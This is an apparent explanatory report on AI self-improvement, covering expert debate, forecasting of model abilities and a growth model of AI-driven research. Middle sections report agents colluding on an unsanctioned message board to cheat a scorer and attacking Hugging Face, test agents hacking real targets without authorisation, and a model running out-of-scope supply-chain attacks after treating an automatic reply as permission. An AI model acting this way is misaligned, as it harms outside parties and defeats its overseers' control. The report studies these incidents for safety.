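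Narayanan doubts that recursive self-improvement (RSI) would bring superintelligence even if it worked. He points out that a company could announce RSI after a model had merely suggested thousands of small changes and kept the ones that scored well, which he calls "glorified hyperparameter search". Replacing the creativity of hundreds of thousands of AI researchers would be a far bigger achievement. He expects early RSI to improve speed and efficiency, which a computer can check, but not creativity, which even people do not know how to test. The hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI and Anthropic systems produced in the autumn make this a little harder to believe, but mathematics has some of the best checkers of any field, so these results fit his account better than comparable results in, say, biology would.

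### Chollet and LeCun on what AI systems lack

François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is impossible. In a summary quoted in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, he wrote that intelligence is "situational" and that the environment, not the brain, currently limits it. Much of human intelligence is stored in books, tools and institutions. Chollet pointed out that children who grow up without human company do not develop normal human abilities, and he doubted that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive for long. If he is right, a machine that improved its own "brain" would soon be held back by its surroundings.

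Yudkowsky answered Chollet passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet had cited a theorem that no method beats chance across all possible problems, and concluded that general intelligence does not exist. Yudkowsky replied that the real world contains only some of those problems, because it is full of patterns. A rule that always gives a coin a 73 per cent chance of heads is perfect only for a coin with that bias. Laplace's rule of succession, which gives heads a probability of (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2) after *M* heads and *N* tails, can learn the bias of any coin. A person can also spot a repeating sequence that Laplace's rule would miss. Each of these three predictors is more general than the one before in any world that has patterns, and nothing suggests that people are the limit.

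On the importance of surroundings, Yudkowsky pointed to AlphaGo Zero, which needed neither the huge store of past games nor the strong teachers that human players rely on. This is a good counterexample to the claim that a machine must draw on a civilisation's knowledge, but a weaker one to the claim about environments. AlphaGo Zero had a perfect environment because a computer can play Go millions of times and determine who won every time, whereas nobody can run a clinical trial or an economy that way.

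In a later interview, *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, Chollet says that recursive self-improvement is real but usually does not explode, because improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. This narrower claim is easier to defend than the claim that an explosion is impossible, and it is close to Thorstad's view. The 2017 essay's statement that all existing AI is "hyper specialized" has held up worst, since one language model can now write software, translate, and prove theorems. Its point about environments has held up better, because self-improving systems still do best where a reliable test can check their work.

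Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has a more specific objection. In September 2026 he called large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to the French magazine *Alliancy*. He has long argued that systems trained mainly to predict text lack a good model of the physical world and cannot plan reliably within it. Agents are completing longer tasks, which counts against the stronger versions of this claim, at least for work on a computer. LeCun may still be right about physical understanding. But a system can write training code or break into a server without understanding the physical world as well as a person does, so his objection would not remove the case for caution.

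### Separate services instead of one self-improving agent

Bostrom and Russell were concerned with agents that pursue a goal. Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people can get superhuman abilities without building a general agent of that kind. He describes AI as a collection of services, each performing a task such as translating a text or designing a product. One service develops new services. When people want an ability that no existing system has, this service builds and trains a system that has it, following human goals, so the collection gains the ability without any system having to rewrite itself.

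A system can be very capable at a limited task. An excellent translation system may need to know a great deal about the world, but that knowledge does not give it any aim beyond translating. Drexler also thinks that people can guide and monitor fast automated research from outside its central loop, without approving every step. He agrees that automated research could lead to an intelligence explosion, and calls it the most direct route to one, but he denies that the explosion needs a powerful agent at its centre.

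In *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, a later essay in his newsletter AI Prospects, Drexler argues that recursive improvement has already begun, through thousands of tools used by many people. For example, researchers once worked out by hand the calculations for adjusting a network's parameters. Software that automated this work made neural networks practical for many more people, some of whom built better tools. Drexler sees no reason for anyone to deliberately build a single autonomous agent, because he believes that systems people can steer are just as useful and less risky.

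This is a persuasive description of how developers *could* build AI, but many companies now sell general agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision, presumably because customers find them convenient. Drexler himself accepts that AI services could help people build dangerous agents, and that researchers need to study how to stop a set of services from behaving like an agent.

The Hugging Face attack makes that last concern more pressing. Drexler had argued that collusion between AI systems is fragile and easy to disrupt, yet OpenAI's agents colluded even though the company had tried to keep them apart. The incident does not refute his design, because those were general agents with broad computer skills, while his services would have narrower tasks and less access. But it shows that dividing a system into many parts is not enough to prevent collusion.

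Drexler's argument also supports some forms of restraint. If safety depends on design, governments have a reason to treat autonomous agents more strictly than limited tools, as Aguirre proposes. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025) similarly calls giving AI the ability to improve itself without proper guidance "fraught with danger for humankind", and recommends that people and AI improve together while there is still time.

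### What restraint would cost

Restraint can do harm even if the danger is real, as Kapoor and Narayanan illustrate with encryption. The US government once restricted its export, proposed guaranteeing the authorities a way to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and later administrations undid most of this, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. Officials had foreseen its usefulness to criminals much more clearly than its benefits to everyone else.

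Kapoor and Narayanan also fear that limits on AI would keep growing. Nuclear controls work partly because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to make. AI has no equivalent, they argue, because its core techniques are widely known and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. A government that wanted to stop dangerous abilities from spreading would have to restrict those models, then access to commercial ones, and eventually what researchers may publish. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of such controls to say where they would stop. MIRI's draft agreement does specify where its controls would stop, but it partly confirms the fear because it would ban some research and monitor even fairly small collections of chips.

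Rules can also protect companies that are already ahead. A large company can afford lawyers, auditors and months of testing more easily than a new one. A cap on training would have a similar effect. Under MIRI's draft, companies that trained their models before the ban could keep selling them without facing new rivals of the same size.

Some proposals avoid this flaw. Amodei's waiting period would apply to models much more capable than their predecessors, so it would mainly slow whoever was in the lead and might help others catch up. Lawmakers can also exempt small developers from the most expensive requirements. It is harder to design a rule that a hostile official cannot misuse, and any government that wanted a favour from a company would value the power to block that company's next model.

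Delay also does harm. Suppose that faster AI research would save a million lives a year. A 90-day delay would then lead to about 250,000 deaths, and a 30-year ban would lead to 30 million. With a world population of 8 billion, the short delay would save more lives than it lost, on average, if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 0.003 percentage points. The ban would have to reduce it by more than about 0.4 points. These are small reductions, which is why people who take extinction seriously are willing to wait. But even if the risk is large, a delay could reduce it by almost nothing if nobody learned anything in that time or other countries carried on.

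### The companies that want self-improvement

Some companies openly pursue self-improving AI. Recursive Superintelligence, a San Francisco company, announced $650 million in funding in May 2026. Richard Socher joined it after founding the chatbot company You.com. Its stated aim, quoted in *What happens when AI starts building itself?* (2026), is "recursive self-improving superintelligence to automate knowledge discovery". The Japanese company Sakana AI has set up a laboratory for the same purpose.

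Thorstad's figures on drug research can be used to argue for this work. If each new discovery takes more effort than the last, progress will slow unless the number of researchers keeps growing, and AI could supply far more of them than universities can. Diseases that now look too difficult or too rare to be worth studying might then get proper attention, so on this view delaying the work is also a serious risk.

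On medicine, Narayanan replies that trials often take 10 to 15 years and need thousands of patients, so faster research on a computer removes only part of the wait. The benefits of medical AI also do not by themselves justify RSI, because specialised tools can help to find drugs without improving themselves. Supporters of RSI would need to show that self-improving systems would do so much better than these tools that the benefit would justify the extra risk.

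*RSI Is the New AGI*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues more cautiously for continuing development. It calls RSI "distant", says that many breakthroughs are still missing, and supports rules for dangerous applications while basic technology advances as fast as possible. However, if RSI is distant, a rule that applied only to RSI would restrict very little for now. The objection is stronger against rules that would also restrict ordinary AI-assisted programming.

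### Are the warnings marketing?

When Anthropic published *When AI builds itself* in June 2026, several critics attacked its motives. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, wrote that the company compares AI to nuclear weapons and then races ahead anyway: "you want the government to save us from... you." He had earlier accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture agenda", meaning it wanted rules that would hold back its rivals (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*). Anthropic rejects this. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, called the company's proposal "the most incredible, cost-free piece of rhetoric". He thought Anthropic did not want a pause and was preparing to go public.

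These charges assume different outcomes. Anthropic can capture regulation only if the government passes rules, whereas talk of a pause requires no sacrifice only if nobody acts on it. Both could be partly true, since a company might want some rules and not others, but evidence for one does not automatically support the other.

The timing of Anthropic's warning gave people grounds for suspicion. The company had filed confidentially for a share offering the week before, soon after investors had valued it at $965 billion, and in February it had dropped its promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Warning that a product may soon be able to build its own successor is also a good way to advertise it. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* quotes Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology, who described the big AI companies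 as joining a "hype train". Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, saw some marketing in the report but also "a lot of very sincere beliefs".

Later events fit Mollick's description better than Marcus's. Anthropic's training delay and OpenAI's pauses were short, but both companies gave something up for them. Some people who give warnings also have little to gain from them. Coxon left Anthropic before any of his shares vested, and Wiener and Good wrote decades before there was an AI industry to promote.

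A bad motive does not make an argument false. Even if Anthropic is exaggerating to attract investors, AI may still be close to improving itself, just as a drug company that profits from treating a disease may be right about how common it is. Judging claims by motive would also count against the other side, since Recursive needs investors to believe that self-improvement is both possible and desirable.

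Motive does matter when people have to take a company's word. Besides its figures on the share of code that AI writes, Anthropic reports that its engineers now ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025. Outsiders cannot fully check these figures, and the company chose which ones to publish. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, accepts that they show the technology is helpful but sees no "great leap". Narayanan's account of software work supports Giansiracusa's view. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was already only about a third of the job, while most of the rest is deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result. Even if AI did all the coding instantly, the whole job would go only one and a half times as fast.

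## Can developers foresee what a model will learn to do?

The case for caution rests on the premise that tests cover only what the testers think to test. If developers can predict what a model will learn, they can write the right tests before training ends, and ordinary testing might be enough. If they can't, a model could have a dangerous skill for months before anyone looks for it, which strengthens the arguments for waiting periods, caps or a ban.

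Predicting a model's score on an existing test is much easier than predicting that it will do something nobody has written a test for. Most of the research concerns existing tests, and even those scores once seemed partly unpredictable.

### Why abilities seem to appear suddenly

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) studied abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack, which they called emergent. Typically, small models did no better than guessing at a task, even after seeing a few worked examples, while models above a certain size did far better. Reasoning in several steps was one such ability. They concluded that nobody could predict these abilities just by extrapolating from the scores of smaller models.

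In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo traced most of these jumps to the way researchers had scored the tests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that scores that count only perfect answers tend to jump, while the probability a model assigns to each correct token rises smoothly.

Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability *p*. If its errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰.

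| Accuracy per token | Share of answers with all ten tokens right |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 0.70 | 0.03 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

An improvement from 0.50 to 0.70 per token barely changes the share of perfect answers, while a smaller improvement, from 0.80 to 0.95, raises that share from about a tenth to more than half. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) adds that researchers usually test only a few sizes of model, so such a curve can look like a flat line followed by a sudden jump.

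The jump in the score matters even with this explanation. A phone number with nine correct digits out of ten reaches the wrong person, and a program with one bad line may not run. For anyone who needs the whole answer, a useful ability can appear suddenly even though the skill behind it grew gradually. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses whether such an ability should still count as emergent. For safety, it matters more whether a developer tracking the gradual measure could have predicted the useful ability.

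Developers can often foresee how a model will do on tasks with short answers, but on long ones a small error in the forecast becomes a large one. A developer who predicts an accuracy of 0.97 per token would expect the model to complete a 100-token task about 5 per cent of the time. If the accuracy turns out to be 0.99, the model will succeed about 37 per cent of the time. Real agents can notice and correct their mistakes, so their results won't match this calculation exactly, but success on long tasks is still sensitive to small improvements in accuracy.

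Some researchers also doubt that the choice of metric explains every jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues criticise the smooth measures. One of these is the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probability a model gives each option and the outcome (1 if the option is correct, 0 if not), so lower is better. On a test with four options per question, each correct equally often, a model that always gives option A a probability of 70 per cent and the others 10 per cent each has an average Brier score of 1.02. A model that always gives each option 25 per cent has a better score, 0.75, although neither model picks the right answer more often than random guessing would.

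Du and colleagues find that some tipping points remain under continuous measures and occur when a model's loss, its average error in predicting text, falls to a certain level. They propose defining emergent abilities by loss instead of model size. If they are right, Pachocki's proposed limit on perplexity, which is calculated from loss, would also limit some abilities. But developers would learn the critical level for an ability only after some model had reached it.

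*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), a review of the dispute, describes work by Lu and colleagues, who attribute supposedly emergent abilities to a combination of memory, knowledge of language and learning from examples in the prompt. On this account, a model may have an ability that goes unnoticed until someone prompts it in the right way.

### How well forecasts have done

Researchers now have better ways to predict test scores. When they control how they train a series of models, accuracy often follows a simple curve as computing power grows, according to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026). *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) presents a method that uses the smaller models in a series to predict how the larger ones will score on six benchmarks in areas such as knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.

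The later stages of training make a model's abilities harder to predict. These stages often bring out abilities the model already has, so two models trained with similar amounts of computing power can score very differently. *Prescriptive Scaling* therefore estimates a boundary near the top of the range of scores for a given amount of computing power. This boundary is more useful for safety than an average, since a developer needs to know what a skilled user might get out of a model. However, developers sometimes train models on the tasks in a test, which can make progress look more predictable than it is.

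Developers can also look inside a model for early signs of an ability. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) examines how small language models learn to copy. If a text mentions "Marlow Finch" once and "Marlow" appears again, a model with this ability predicts "Finch". Part of the network must first learn to look back at the preceding token. In five public series of models, the measure of this earlier step had risen to about ten times its starting level after roughly a billion tokens of training, when the models could still hardly copy. By the next saved version, they could copy well. The researchers had said their claim would be refuted if copying appeared before the earlier step, and it never did.

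This is good evidence that some sudden changes have warning signs. But the largest model had only 410 million parameters, while Google's PaLM had 540 billion in 2022. The researchers also knew which precursors to look for, because earlier work had established how models copy. Nobody has a comparable list for abilities such as running a fraud. Even in this simple case, the researchers had to replace their definition of when the ability appeared, because one unusual result late in training invalidated it. The smallest model also later lost much of the ability.

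Forecasts about frontier models have been less accurate. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network for testing AI hacking ability. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. By the start of December, two had. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in every attempt it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The institute had raised its forecasts throughout the year, but models still improved faster than it predicted, according to cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*.

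The result is less alarming than it sounds. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the test conditions, which included disabled safeguards and no security staff to respond to an attack. A mistake in the network also gave the models a better starting position than the institute intended. But the institute presumably knew about most of the other conditions when it made its prediction, so they do little to explain why the prediction was wrong. The network mistake is a better explanation, though it is hard to know how much it helped the models.

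OpenAI foresaw the general direction of its models' hacking ability. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports the company's warning that some future models might reach the "High" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. Scores on hacking exercises had just risen from 27 to 76 per cent between August and November 2025. OpenAI seems to have had much less notice of the next level, "Critical". On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, it announced that it could not rule out that level of ability in Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on tests from the previous few days and the judgment of experts.

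People expected models to get better at hacking, but were surprised by how soon models could defeat a particular defence. A developer can prepare for this kind of surprise by testing more often and leaving a wide margin for error. Preparing for a skill that nobody has thought of is much harder, and the record on hacking provides little evidence about how often such skills appear.

### The model that had supposedly taught itself Bengali

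Claims about wholly unexpected skills need careful checking. In April 2023, the American television programme *60 Minutes* reported that a Google model had adapted by itself to Bengali, a language it was not trained to know. James Manyika, a Google vice-president, told the programme that the model could "translate all of Bengali" after very little prompting. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called such systems a "black box" that even people in the field did not fully understand.

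The model was PaLM, and Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's AI ethics team, found that Google's paper listed Bengali in the model's training data. BuzzFeed News reported that Bengali made up 0.026 per cent of the data, or 260,000 words in every billion, enough to fill two or three novels. Mitchell argued that prompting the model in Bengali had simply drawn on what it had already learned of the language. The linguist Emily Bender asked what "all of Bengali" meant and how anyone had tested it, an objection that AIwire (2023) also reports.

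Google replied that it had never denied training PaLM on Bengali. It claimed that it had trained the model to complete sentences, but not to translate or answer questions. Google Research likewise says that PaLM learned only to predict the next token, from a large amount of multilingual text and code, and could then do many tasks it hadn't been specifically trained to do.

Google's narrower claim may be true. Bengali was in the training data, so the model did not teach itself the language, but translation could still be an untaught capability if the data did not demonstrate it. Pichai said in 2022 that PaLM had never seen the same sentences in Bengali and English. However, text gathered on this scale could include pages in both languages, and each would be a small example of translation. Only a search of the data could show whether it contained such pages.

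Outsiders usually can't search a model's training data for examples of a skill. *Brain in a Vat* notes that when developers keep this data private, nobody else can tell whether a model has learned a general method or is reproducing something from the data. Developers have a commercial reason to describe a skill as mysterious, and campaigners may also find that description useful. Someone should therefore check whether the data contained examples of an "untaught" skill before anyone uses it as evidence for or against restraint.

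### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

The same check is necessary when a system does something that nobody requested. The best-documented case is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found during six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files to study.

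OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and some had impossible tasks, though the makers of the hacking test had not intended this. These agents looked for ways to cheat and discovered that other agents were running at the same time. One of them set up the message board that about 1,200 eventually used, and many worked together on a way to make the automatic scorer pass them. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer worked. They were trying to get around a check on their methods, but OpenAI was not running that check.

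The agents organised themselves to a surprising degree. One coordinator sent roughly a tenth of the assignments on the board during its active periods, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. METR thinks the group reached milestones that even a long-running single agent of similar ability probably could not have. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and over 90 per cent of them took part. They recognised that the attack was out of scope and wrote that helping the group's research would be useful. By the end of the period METR studied, the agents had still not found a general way to fool the scorer.

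METR's account has limits. Its investigators had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and they say these agents are often unreliable. The records lacked a small part of the activity. The investigators could not run the main model involved, and their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

Because of that last limit, it is unclear whether OpenAI could have foreseen the attack. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, two months before the attack. If so, agents were already coordinating before July, and a thorough review of the training records might have revealed it. The attack could still have been unexpected, since agents that share tips on a message board don't necessarily go on to attack another company.

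The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to be able to look for the origin of such behaviour in the training data. They would search the data for similar incidents and remove parts of it to see whether the behaviour changes. Mitchell made the same kind of check on PaLM, though much less was at stake.

Even specialists in this kind of risk did not expect the attack. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity, called it "an absolutely wild incident" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Their surprise is reasonable evidence that others would have missed it too, but it doesn't show that there were no warning signs.

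### Attacks in a simulation

AISI had a similar experience when it ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models. In ten of those runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations on the internet without authorisation. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, AISI admitted that the agents' initiative had surprised it, but also that its own test design choices had partly enabled that initiative.

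The programmer Simon Willison found the behaviour "entirely unsurprising". The institute had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Willison was writing with hindsight, but he has a point, because an agent with a hard hacking task and access to real targets may well use them. Another AISI study gives him some support. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model in the study sometimes cheated in hacking tests. The institute defined cheating as pursuing a goal through an action that was out of scope or expressly prohibited.

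AISI then designed a pre-release test for GPT-6 Astra based on the summer's incidents. The model worked on a difficult security task in a simulation, so it could not harm real systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope software suppliers in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. When the institute rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed such an attack.

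Astra often asked for permission first, while the two older models never did. An automatic reply told Astra to use its best judgment, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. A clear refusal from a person might have prevented some of the attacks, though the test could not show how many.

The institute had switched off the filters that normally block this kind of activity, so the figures don't show how often the public version of Astra would attack anyone. The model may also have behaved differently because it detected signs that the situation was simulated. The measured rate could be too high if Astra acted as though nothing real was at stake, or too low if it acted as though it was being watched. The institute says only that the model could possibly attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

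OpenAI's own tests seem to show the opposite. OpenAI says in its safety report for Astra that the model is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. On more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. Both results could be right, because a model may behave better in everyday programming and worse on very hard security problems. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* points out that flags for less serious misbehaviour were almost exactly as common as before.

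Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who worked on the Hugging Face investigation, found OpenAI's improvements discouraging. According to the news site Transformer, he took the fall in some specific kinds of misbehaviour from a high rate to almost zero as a sign that the company was playing "whack-a-mole" and leaving the underlying cause alone. This is a plausible reading of the two sets of results, but they don't prove it. Training against particular failures may also reduce related ones, which could be checked by testing for failures that the training did not target.

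AISI's test for Astra had a similar limit, because AISI looked for behavior already seen in other models. The institute argues that past incidents are valuable for designing tests, and its results support this. It also says that how to spot unprecedented failures remains an urgent, open technical question.

### New abilities and new uses of old ones

An unforeseen capability is a skill the developer did not know a model had, while an unforeseen use is something a model does with a skill the developer already knew about. The two call for different precautions, though people often treat them as the same.

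The Hugging Face attack was mostly an unforeseen use. OpenAI knew that the agents had some hacking skills, but no one could have predicted from even a perfect forecast of their scores that they would attack another company. Better isolation, monitoring messages between agents, and removing the impossible tasks might have helped. OpenAI's later pauses in training gave it time for such precautions. Zero Energy, by contrast, involved an unexpected level of capability, for which the right response is earlier testing and stronger defences.

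Each agent at OpenAI may have had only skills that the company knew about, while the group, by cooperating, could do more than any of its members. A developer who tests one agent at a time will miss such an ability, however good the tests are. The developer would also have to test large groups, which is expensive and needs reliable containment.

The distinction partly supports Kapoor and Narayanan's argument that safety depends on what a system can access, but more capable systems need stronger containment. The institute warns that isolation and monitoring could become less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee, so developers who rely on containment still need good forecasts of their models' capabilities.

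Capability thresholds also leave a gap. A model could stay below a company's threshold for dangerous hacking and still use its modest skills without permission, and rules that apply only once a model reaches the threshold would not cover this. Developers would need separate tests of what models tend to do. These are harder to design because a model's behaviour depends on its instructions, its surroundings and perhaps whether it detects signs that it is being tested.

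### Scoring forecasts made before training

The dispute over foresight would be easier to settle if developers recorded their forecasts before training a model and outsiders scored them afterwards. A developer planning a frontier model would list tests of important abilities and give the probability that the finished model would pass each one. Independent forecasters would make their own forecasts from the same information about the planned training. An outside body would keep the forecasts until the model was ready, then run the tests.

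The Brier score works well for this purpose. For a yes-or-no question, the simplest version is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. If an event happened, a forecaster who gave it a 10 per cent chance would get a penalty of 0.81, while one who gave it 50 per cent would get 0.25. Averages over many forecasts would show who had real foresight. They should also be compared with the score of a simple rule, such as assuming that last year's trend will continue, because a developer that can't beat this rule has no special insight into its own models.

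AISI's failed prediction about Zero Energy is an example of what such a record would contain. One miss shows little, because even an excellent forecaster who gives ten events a 10 per cent chance each should expect one to happen. A run of misses in the same direction would be more worrying, and the institute's repeated upward revisions suggest that forecasters are making them.

The forecasts would have to specify the conditions of each test. AISI has found that raising the cap on an agent's computing power changes its measured ability and even how fast frontier models seem to improve. If the cap weren't fixed, a developer could make a forecast come true by allowing the agent little computing power. A company that has promised to pause at a threshold would have an obvious reason to do this. Outside testers should therefore set the cap and check whether the model cheated.

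Forecasts of how a model will do on a list of tests would still miss abilities that the tests don't cover. Independent testers could spend a fixed period looking for important skills or behaviour that no one had forecast, check whether the training data contained examples, and publish what they found. Many such findings would strengthen the case for waiting periods or a ban, but a lack of them would be weaker evidence for relying on ordinary testing, because the testers might not have thought to look for the right things.

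If forecasts proved accurate over several generations of models and the searches found little, it would be reasonable to rely more on thresholds and ordinary tests. Yudkowsky and Soares would probably not accept this record as proof of safety, because they expect the decisive failure to come from a system far more capable than any it covers. But if developers kept failing to predict even the models they can still study safely, it would be hard to justify trusting their forecasts about more dangerous ones.

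## Does AI that builds AI speed up its own progress?

If each model helps developers build the next one sooner, they have less time to test their forecasts. AI already does some of this work. People disagree about whether the gains compound and progress keeps accelerating without more researchers or chips, or whether AI gives research a one-time boost and progress slows again as the easy ideas run out. A simple economic growth model shows what the answer depends on.

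### A model of research that feeds on itself

Let A stand for the level of AI software, meaning how much useful AI a developer gets from a given stock of chips. If a better algorithm lets the same chips run twice as many copies of an equally good model, A has doubled. In the model, A grows at a proportional rate g:

g = c · E^λ · A^(−β)

Here E is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much extra effort increases progress. At λ = 1, doubling the effort doubles progress, and λ is lower if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how much harder improvements become as the software gets better. If β is positive and the number of researchers stays the same, growth slows.

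Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When A doubles, the chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E rises in step with A. Putting A in place of E gives:

g = c · A^(λ − β)

Growth accelerates if the returns to research, r = λ/β, are above 1. When λ = 1, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

Each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. With λ = 1 and β = 0.8, r is 1.25 and each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last. With β = 1.25, r is 0.8 and each takes 1.19 times as long. These small differences compound, as the table shows for a first doubling of six months.

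| r | First doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 6 months | 1.7 months | 2.9 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 6 months | 29 months | 12.3 years |

At r = 1.25, the doubling time shrinks so quickly that, in theory, infinitely many doublings fit into less than four years. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, call this hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises as the quantity grows. They add that friction usually turns such growth into an S-curve long before anything becomes infinite, and that nobody knows at what point this would happen for AI research.

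Even at r = 0.8, where there is no explosion, software would become eight times as efficient in under two years. Anyone who worries mainly that reviewers cannot keep up therefore has reason for concern whether r is above or below 1.

### What the estimates of r can tell us

The model assumes that AI does all of the research, that λ and β never change, and that developers can use each improvement immediately. It also leaves out the chips that experiments need. If many AI researchers pursue the same ideas, λ might be 0.5 instead of 1. With β = 0.8, r then falls to 0.63 and each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the last. The model also underestimates growth in one respect, because better software can produce smarter researchers as well as more of them. Effort would then rise faster than A, and growth could accelerate even with r somewhat below 1.

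Researchers estimate r by comparing past improvements in software with the effort that went into them. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the computing needed to train a model to a given standard falls by a factor of three to six each year. A threefold gain is 1.6 doublings, so r would be 1.6 if cumulative research effort doubled in the same year, 1 if it tripled, and about 0.7 if it grew fivefold. With a sixfold gain, r would be above 1 in all three cases.

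The result therefore depends heavily on whether researchers measure effort by staff, salaries or experiments. Chan and colleagues' central estimates are all above 1, which makes an accelerating loop plausible, but the intervals are too wide to rule out any row of the table.

### Whether researchers can replace chips

Even a million AI researchers would need chips to test their new ideas. Anthropic argues that AI can drive progress without brilliant ideas, because large-scale research depends mostly on tools and resources, which determine how many experiments people can run and how quickly. That is a fair answer to people who think human insight is the bottleneck, but it makes a loop that runs on software alone less likely, since chips are among those resources.

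Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of research is proportional to (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45. By this formula, a company would need about 3.5 times as much research labour to double the pace with the same chips.

The formula raises the threshold for an explosion. If the chips stay fixed while AI labour rises with A, effort rises only as A^0.55, so growth accelerates only if r is above 1.8. In the case with r = 1.25, each doubling would take 1.19 times as long as the last instead of 0.87 times, so growth would slow down rather than accelerate.

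People who expect labour to replace chips can answer that good researchers waste fewer experiments by choosing better ones, stopping failing runs early and trying ideas on small models first. More efficient software also lets the same chips run more experiments. Sceptics can reply that what works in a small model may fail in a large one, so researchers must keep testing on models close to the size they want to build. For example, Anthropic's agents did well on an open problem in AI safety, but the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

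The answer depends mainly on how much faster research becomes when labour is extremely plentiful. Under Greenblatt's formula, a thousand times as much labour on the same chips makes research about 45 times faster. Economists use another standard formula for inputs that are poor substitutes for each other. Under that formula, with the same weights and a moderately low degree of substitution (an elasticity of 0.5), the same increase in labour makes research only 2.2 times faster, and adding even more has no noticeable effect.

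For small changes, however, the two formulas give similar results. Doubling labour speeds up research by 46 per cent under the first and 38 per cent under the second. The formulas are very hard to tell apart using data from a period when labour and computing power grew together, which helps explain why Chan and colleagues called the evidence on computing power mixed.

The stock of chips is growing. Kwa estimates that computing power triples each year, which under Greenblatt's formula would make research about 1.6 times faster each year without any extra labour. Progress can therefore accelerate for a while even if software alone could not sustain that acceleration. Genewein and colleagues attribute most of the growth in computing power to spending, which has risen about 2.5 times a year, while chip performance for the same money has risen about 1.5 times a year. Spending cannot grow at that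 rate for long, because ten more years would multiply it by about 9,500. Once spending slows, faster growth would have to come from better chips, factories and power stations, and AI would have to speed up physical work as well as programming.

### The slowest step

Amdahl's law also applies to research. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster, the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. If AI cannot speed up 10 per cent of the work, making the other 90 per cent ten times faster makes the whole job 5.3 times faster. Making that 90 per cent a hundred times faster makes the whole job 9.2 times faster, and no further speedup of that part can bring the total above ten.

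That limit holds only as long as the job stays the same, and a company can shorten, replace or drop a slow step. If people cannot read code as fast as AI writes it, the company can hire more reviewers, let AI do the reviewing, or review less. The last two options remove the bottleneck by giving up some of the human understanding that supporters of speed limits want to protect.

### What Anthropic's figures measure

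Most of the public data on AI-assisted AI research comes from Anthropic. All but the last of these figures appeared in June 2026.

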